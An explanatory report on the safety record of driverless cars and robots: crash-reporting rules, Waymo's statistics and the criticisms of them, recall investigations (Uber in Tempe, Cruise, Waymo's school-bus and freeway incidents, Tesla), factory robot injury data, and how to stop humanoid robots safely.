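Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers ADSs and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. At first, ADS operators had to report almost any contact. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, narrowed this requirement.

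| Type of crash | ADS | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital visit, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | within five days | within five days |
| Tow-away with none of the above | within five days | no report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | by the middle of the next month | no report |
| Smaller damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | by the middle of the next month | no report |
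| Smaller damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | no report | no report |

Totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable, and a fall in reports may reflect only the new threshold. Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for no longer requiring reports of tow-away crashes involving cars with driver assistance.

The change may also affect Waymo's injury count. Waymo says the order requires a report of every crash with an alleged injury, but the 2025 text is narrower. For example, it no longer requires a report if another car bumps a stationary Waymo from behind, the damage is under $1,000, and the passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. If Waymo reports only what it must, such injuries have dropped out of its count since June 2025 but remain in the human benchmark. The effect is probably small, because repairs easily cost more than $1,000, and it can't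 explain the results for serious injuries or airbags.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. These are among the most useful items for an outside analyst. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives they read had some text blacked out, and some were blacked out completely.

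The lack of mileage data is the larger gap. IIHS wants companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This is a reasonable way to find defects, but the public can't calculate a crash rate for any company that doesn't volunteer its mileage. The order is due to expire in 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, so the question may come up again.

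### Other operators

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) is an early comparison of two driverless fleets in San Francisco, one of them run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It uses mileage that companies gave to a California regulator.

| Fleet in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
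| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.46 million | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless service | 0.27 million | 63.9 |

Cruise crashed about four times as often as the Uber drivers. Waymo's figure is based on only 14 crashes, so its true rate could have been between about 8 and 24 per million miles, and the data couldn't show that it was safer than an Uber driver. The human benchmark was uncertain too. Two other estimates for ride-hail drivers in the city were 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, and compared with the higher one, Cruise would have looked only slightly worse than a human. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Its record is a good reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

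For most other operators, the public has crash counts but not the number of miles driven. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 crashes in the IIHS data through 2024, ten of them possibly serious enough for a police report. Those ten would be a worse rate than the study's human average if the cars had driven two million miles, but a much better one if they had driven ten million. Nearly all of Zoox's crashes happened with a human supervisor, so they are weak evidence of how its cars drive alone.

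The federal data cover both Tesla's consumer cars and its robotaxis. The consumer cars have driver assistance, which falls under the looser reporting rules. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Waymo's sensors detect nearly every contact, so its more complete records can make it look worse than Tesla. Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025, comes under the stricter rules for automated driving systems. But Tesla employees rode in the cars to intervene, and in 2025 the company withheld its crash narratives as confidential, so outsiders could see how severe a crash was but not how it happened.

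Baidu's Apollo Go operates mainly in China. The American order covers only crashes on American roads, so Apollo Go's crashes in China don't appear in the data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging the industry's safety claims.

When mileage is missing, crashes can be compared by type instead of by rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files reports. A crash type's share of the total shrinks if it falls by more than the total, and grows if it falls by less. For example, Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers, yet they make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. A large share may therefore mean only that other types have fallen further, and a fleet with a very high crash rate could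 have the same mix as a safe one.

### Criticisms of Waymo's figures

Waymo's employees wrote the main papers and run the data page. The company lets others check its work by publishing the identifier of each federal report, the outcomes it assigned and its miles by district. The IIHS study is a stronger check because its researchers classified the crashes themselves and used a different human benchmark. It found similar reductions, but it still used Waymo's mileage figures. It also included only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few to confirm Waymo's results for people outside cars. The cyclist crash rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

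The newness of Waymo's cars accounts for very little of its advantage over human drivers in injury claims. Some critics argue that comparing modern cars with an ageing human fleet is unfair, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that the comparison mostly demonstrates automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, who had fewer claims than human drivers overall.

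Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the average human driver far too low a standard, and the UN and British rules use a careful driver instead. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. This is true, so the company compares its cars with a model of an attentive driver in simulation. The fleet figures show that replacing average drivers with Waymos would reduce injuries, but they don't show whether the cars meet the careful-driver standard.

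Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because nobody is inside to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a Waymo with no occupants. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes with people in the Waymo. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This reply is convincing, because a drop caused mainly by empty seats would not appear in the count of crashes with airbag deployments.

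The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a result. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service because of problems around construction sites. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates. A driverless car's mistakes could be more severe there than in the city, so the 82% figure doesn't apply there. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

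Waymo changed its software many times over these miles. The company pools all versions because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and much of the pooled data comes from recent versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026. The published Phoenix rates imply about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in those six months, compared with 0.58 before, so there is no sign that newer versions are worse in Phoenix.

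But pooling the data would hide a short-lived fault. Waymo drove nearly four million miles a week in early 2026. If an update doubled the injury rate for one week before engineers withdrew it, the fault would add two or three crashes to a total of 182.

An average can hide a permanent weakness in the same way. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down rare cases, Infobae reported. Suppose a car meets a certain road layout once in 500,000 miles and injures someone there one time in a hundred, ten times as often as a human driver would. Over Waymo's whole mileage, that would cause about five extra injury crashes and change the 82% reduction by half a percentage point. To notice the pattern, an analyst would have to read the crash narratives, a method that Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable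 as the fleets grow.

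## Investigations and recalls after failures on the road

Investigators reconstruct single events from a car's logs and cameras to find recurring mistakes that may not show up in a fleet's average. Two federal agencies do this in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable causes and recommends changes, but can't require anyone to adopt them.

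When a company recalls driverless cars, it tells NHTSA what the defect is and how it will fix it. The fix is usually a software update, which the company may have installed before it files, and the cars usually stay on the road. The important questions are what the vehicle detected, what it decided, which limit it broke, what the fix was, and whether the fix lasted.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated-driving division, with a safety driver behind the wheel, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

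| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
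| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked and the car tracked her until the crash, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time the label changed, the software treated the walking woman as an object that had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, not across it.

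A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have given the car enough room to stop. It was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It relied on the safety driver to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and in that case the software was designed to slow the car only gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph, ignoring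 the time brakes take to build up. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as permitted even when a crash was unavoidable. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again. These changes address the failures directly, but they never had a demanding test on the road because Uber sold the division in 2020 without having run a driverless service.

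### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

A car that has just hit someone should not move until somebody knows where that person is, but this car pulled over after the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision detection software determines whether the car stays put or pulls out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact was. It misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, which caused the car to pull over.

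The engineering firm Exponent found two more errors (Carrier Management, 2024). A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software only briefly detected them and neither classified nor tracked them. The car also had no reason to pull over, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept it from registering this.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The San Francisco comparison with Uber drivers covered only 0.73 million driverless Cruise miles, so counting crashes over that distance would almost certainly have missed the fault. Cruise reported that the updated car would have stayed still in the October collision, which shows only that the update handles the case it was written for. Cruise never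 returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

The case also shows how much investigators depend on the company for information. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's conduct in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. The report's account of what Cruise intended deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors commissioned it and its writers didn't interview the regulators.

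### Waymo cars and school buses

Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, which has by far the largest American driverless fleet. The table lists five of its recalls.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software installed before filing |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but drove on | Only interim driving restrictions when filed |
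| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software installed by 29 June |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final remedy when filed |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after an officer had stopped the car | New software installed before filing |

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car leaving a side street, passing close to children getting off, and turning left across the front of the bus. The Austin school district then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according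 to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

The cars had generally detected the school bus. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they slowed or stopped, then set off too early. Waymo had designed its system not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. This feature caused no known problems of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved to get out of the way.

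A change to one part of the software had made an older feature dangerous. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, identified the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it about the software updates. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet, but that can't explain the violations that followed the December recall and brought the district's total to 23 by late January, according to Education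 Week (2026).

One of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

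The November update corrected the car's priorities, but in this case the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. A fix for one cause can therefore work while violations from another continue. The cars may also have other faults around school buses that investigators haven't identified.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

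### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his car sped up as it approached the construction and that police chased it.

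According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the behaviour occurred sometimes because the system didn't recognise the construction zone, and sometimes because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second error can occur even if the car has detected every cone.

Many planning programs add up penalties for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose, for example, that staying behind a merging lorry scores 8 for collision risk, while driving between the cones into a closed lane scores 5, so the car enters the closed lane. Raising the closed-lane penalty to 50 would keep the car out, but it might also keep it out on the rare occasion when entering the lane was the only way to avoid a crash.

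In its June recall, Waymo improved how its cars recognize construction zones, ranked these zones above other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

The remedy did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Waymo cars were involved in eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of the next recall. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day a car in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

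On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows, among other things, that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

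Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every city and filed recall 26E086. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents but was still working on the final remedy. For now, keeping the cars off freeways is the more dependable protection because it works whatever is wrong with the software.

### Floodwater and a forgotten signal

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. The car's perception system worked, but slowing down was the wrong response because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

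On the day of the incident, Waymo began narrowing its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. CBS News reported that in May Waymo still had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions were evidently too narrow.

Recall 26E087 began with a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

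An officer's signal to stop applies until the officer changes it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer. The car behaved as if the signal had ended when the officer disappeared from view. Eight years earlier, Uber's software also stopped using information it still needed when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it relabelled her.

Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The fleet therefore drove without it for four months after the collision. The update is too recent to know whether it will work reliably.

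### The child in Santa Monica

A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The car may not have broken any traffic rule, and Waymo says it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo's model of an attentive driver predicted an impact at 14 mph. Because a car's energy grows with the square of its speed, an impact at under 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

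NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the child, a nine-year-old girl, got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV ahead. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school. The speed limit where it hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

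If the car had been driving at the earlier limit of 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car used more road slowing from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253) than it would have needed to stop from 15 mph with the same braking (15² = 225).

That doesn't prove that 17 mph was careless, since many careful drivers speed up a little after leaving a slow zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary account of the car's response after the impact is reassuring. It says the car stopped almost at once and moved to the kerb only after a remote assistant had called the emergency services.

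The child had minor injuries. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and neither agency had announced a finding of fault by late November. Waymo hasn't announced a recall over the collision.

### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Federal findings on Tesla mostly concern driver assistance, which a human must supervise. NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. The agency mainly criticized Autopilot for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. Crashes continued in cars with the update, so NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate.

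The agency is also investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable system for consumer cars that still needs a supervising driver. The investigation follows 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Drivers alleged, among other things, that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. In these cases investigators have to examine the driver as well as the software, as the NTSB did in Tempe.

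There is much less evidence on Tesla's driverless service. Regulators looked into videos from 2025 that showed robotaxis in Austin braking suddenly or going straight through an intersection, but those cars had employees on board as supervisors. In September 2026 Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026), the agency is checking whether Tesla properly certified the vehicle under federal standards. The result will therefore provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives.

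### A riderless bicycle in Japan

In October 2023, a driverless cart carrying passengers in the Japanese town of Eiheiji touched a bicycle left at the roadside. Nobody was hurt. The cause of the accident is unusually easy to trace to training data. The cart belonged to the first service in Japan with permission to run without a driver.

AIST, the national research institute that had helped develop the cart, found that the cart's camera software had been trained on too few images of bicycles without riders. The software didn't recognise the bicycle in time, so the cart didn't stop. The developers trained the software on more such images, and the service reopened in March 2024. The added training should help with riderless bicycles, but it doesn't identify which other objects are too rare in the training images.

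### Why the cars missed rules more often than obstacles

In most of the Waymo cases, the car broke a rule or did not follow a temporary instruction but avoided other road users. None of the reported school-bus or closed-lane incidents ended in a collision. Waymo stated in its school-bus filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people were fully functional as the cars drove past.

To avoid a collision, a car needs the positions and likely movements of nearby objects, and the same calculation works on every street. It needs different information to follow temporary traffic instructions. For example, it has to work out which lane a row of cones closes, or remember an officer's gesture. Distance rules don't cover these instructions, which may apply for only an hour and often contradict the map or the traffic lights.

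Tests that count only collisions and serious injuries, as Waymo's scenario tests did, can also miss such errors. A simulated car that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would have passed those tests.

These violations could have caused harm because traffic rules often protect people whom a driver can't see. In the earlier parked-car example, even the faster-reacting car hit a person who appeared 6 metres ahead, and a child could run out from behind a bus just as close. Staying stopped protects the child without requiring the car to detect anyone. The collision on 8 May happened because the car moved despite the officer's signal, which was protecting it from a vehicle it couldn't see.

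### What the cases can't show about frequency

Investigators seldom count the times a car acted correctly, so their count of failures doesn't give a failure rate. Austin's 23 violations would be an alarming rate of more than one in a hundred if they came from 2,000 encounters with stopped school buses, but only about one in 9,000 if they came from 200,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number needed, which is how often each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus. To compare the cars with people, analysts would also need the violation rate for human drivers on the same streets. Five of them passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that the rate isn't negligible.

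Which failures become known also depends on whether someone records them. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, but a car that ignores a traffic cone at night may leave no public record. NHTSA reasoned in 2025 that earlier incidents like the one in Atlanta were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In June 2026 CNN collected hundreds of allegations of dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, and Waymo replied that these were largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Both could be right, because hundreds of incidents can be a tiny share of a large fleet's trips. A growing fleet will also produce more reports even if each car drives as well as before.

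Incidents in a fleet aren't independent, because every car runs much the same software. The 13 construction-zone entries behind the June recall happened on three days. If the entries were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same amount of driving would be 7 to 22. If each day counts as one event, the interval for the expected number of such days is 0.6 to 8.8, which is far too wide to show whether a software update has made them rarer.

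## Injury records from factories and the case of humanoid robots

In the United States, the operator of a driverless car must report a serious crash to NHTSA within five days and include the version of the driving software. Factory owners file no equivalent report for robots. The codes for classifying workplace injuries also had no separate category for robots, so researchers have had to search written accident descriptions for words such as "robot" or "driverless" and check each match by hand.

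### Who gets hurt by industrial robots

Layne (2023) used this method in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* and found 41 deaths. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases and mobile in seven. In at least 32 cases, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power.

At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths include the job, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs are dangerous because a jammed robot may still have power, and removing the blockage or wiping the sensor can restart it. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up and crushed them. Another was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. The deaths of 1979 and 1981 also happened after someone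 went in to deal with a problem.

A gate that stops a robot when opened doesn't protect someone who closes it from the inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces an OSHA entry from February 2019 about a worker who entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door, after which the robot arm ruptured the worker's intestines. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) recounts a case at Tesla's Texas factory in which someone forgot to switch off one of three robots on the line. According to witnesses, a robot built to move aluminium parts pinned a software engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm.

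Workers survive most robot accidents. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) lists 77 robot accidents from the severe-injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots mainly broke bones in the legs and feet, presumably because they run into people near floor level.

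Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, studied a much larger set of injuries, including minor ones. About 85% of the claims covered only medical care and at most a week off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

| | US deaths, 1992–2017 | OSHA severe injuries, 2015–2022 | Ohio claims, 2001–2020 |
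|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Fixed robots | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| Type unclear | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with how a robot moved. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and a tenth from slips, trips and falls. In 19% of claims the robot had no power at the time.

Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative", a label that covered jobs such as assembly, material handling and welding. Many of the robots involved may have been ordinary industrial arms, and for 55% of claims the researchers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage. The 76% figure therefore doesn't show that robots designed for contact with people cause three quarters of injuries.

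### Missing information about controllers and hours

None of these studies can separate injuries involving learned controllers from those involving written programs. The descriptions of deaths leave out brand names, and the Ohio claim descriptions are only one to three sentences long. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. That would help, but the same arm can run a written program one week and a learned policy the next, so investigators would also need the software version.

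Judging by the dates, nearly all these robots probably ran hand-written programs. The count of deaths stops in 2017, six years before RT-2, and the Ohio claims stop in 2020. No newer national count seems to have replaced Layne's, since NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), an overview last updated in October 2026, still cites it.

It is also hard to tell from the type of accident whether a learned controller caused it. *Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorted 303 accident reports into seven groups, including unexpected activation, faulty commands, and errors in sensors and signals. A learned controller could cause accidents in any of these three groups. But a report of a "sensor error" may not show whether the camera was broken or a network misread a good image.

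Even the number of deaths is uncertain. EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, while Layne found 41 over a longer period. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a robot. Layne thinks 41 is probably too low because the search could miss descriptions that didn't use its search terms.

The OSHA reports cover only 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, because the others run their own workplace-safety programmes. Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred, is not covered. The Ohio data leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include some of the heaviest users of robots.

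Injury counts also have to be divided by the number of robots or workers to give a rate. Deaths stayed fairly level over the 26 years Layne studied, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed that trend, the death rate per robot fell. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but claims would also fall if fewer people worked near robots. They had no reliable employee counts from which to calculate a rate.

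For a machine that works beside people, deaths should be measured against the hours when someone is within reach, rather than all the hours the robot runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 American robots each ran 4,000 hours a year. Layne's average of 1.6 deaths a year would then be one death per 500 million robot hours. But most industrial robots work with nobody in reach. If someone was within reach for 1% of those hours, the rate would be one death per five million hours of exposure, a hundred times higher. This second rate is the right comparison for a robot that works next to people all day, but nobody collects the data needed to calculate it.

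Driverless cars are much easier to assess than factory robots, because Waymo publishes its mileage and its cars share the road with other people for nearly all of those miles. No robot maker publishes comparable figures for factories.

### Why switching off a humanoid is dangerous

Factories usually respond to danger by cutting a machine's power, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

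The average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. All but two of the models in the report's database have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

A rough calculation shows how hard such a robot could hit someone. Treat it as a stiff, uniform rod of mass m and length L that pivots at the feet. When the top has dropped to height h, the centre has dropped by half as much, and the energy released equals the energy of rotation:

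mg(L − h)/2 = mv²/6, so v = √(3g(L − h))

Here v is the speed of the top and g is 9.81 m/s². For a robot 1.63 metres tall and a child whose head is 1 metre above the floor, v is 4.3 m/s. The rough contact limit worked out earlier for an adult's breastbone was 0.18 m/s. A real robot bends at the joints and may fall more slowly, but its top would have to move at less than a twentieth of the calculated speed to meet that limit.

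Falling also changes the distance rule. In the earlier example, an arm had to be stationary by the time a person was 0.49 metres away. A stationary humanoid that loses power can fall and hit anyone within about 1.63 metres, or farther if its arms are stretched out.

The stop function therefore has to keep the robot balanced until it reaches a posture from which it can't fall far. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train the software that keeps a humanoid balanced. If the stop depends on that software, a learned controller becomes part of the safety function.

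### Barriers, crouching and wheels

The simplest protection is to keep people away from the robot. Mint reported that in mid-2026, robots from the American company Agility were working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. A barrier works whatever the controller does, as long as the robot can't break it or fall over it. But a barrier also removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid, which is that it can work in spaces built for people.

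A cage also does not protect workers who go inside it for maintenance, which is when most of the workers in Layne's study died. With an industrial arm, the worker should cut the power and lock the switch before entering. With a humanoid, someone first has to make the robot sit down or secure it from above, because it could otherwise fall when the power is cut.

In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, a humanoid for use nearer to people. Its sensors continuously check for people. When they detect someone, the robot can move out of the way, stand still or sit down, depending on the situation (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting brings the robot's weight close to the floor, so it has little distance to fall.

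The robot has to finish sitting before a person comes within falling distance. Suppose the sensors and computer need 0.15 seconds, sitting down takes 2 seconds, and the person walks at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.4 metres in that time, and the robot is 1.63 metres tall, so it must detect the person at least about 5 metres away. In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. A corner 3 metres away would leave it too little time in this example. The video shows that the robot can do the movement, but not how often it would detect someone in time.

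Tangermann names Amazon and Toyota among the companies that use Agility's robots, but doesn't say how they keep the robots apart from workers. The cage at the auto-parts factory is still the clearest evidence of what a 2026 deployment looks like.

Sensors mounted around the workspace could detect people around corners. Fort Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, makes controllers that combine information from several sensors and send the robot a person's position and pose. The robot can then start to sit down before its own cameras detect the person. But this makes it depend on a link to other equipment, and if the link fails, the safe assumption is that someone is there.

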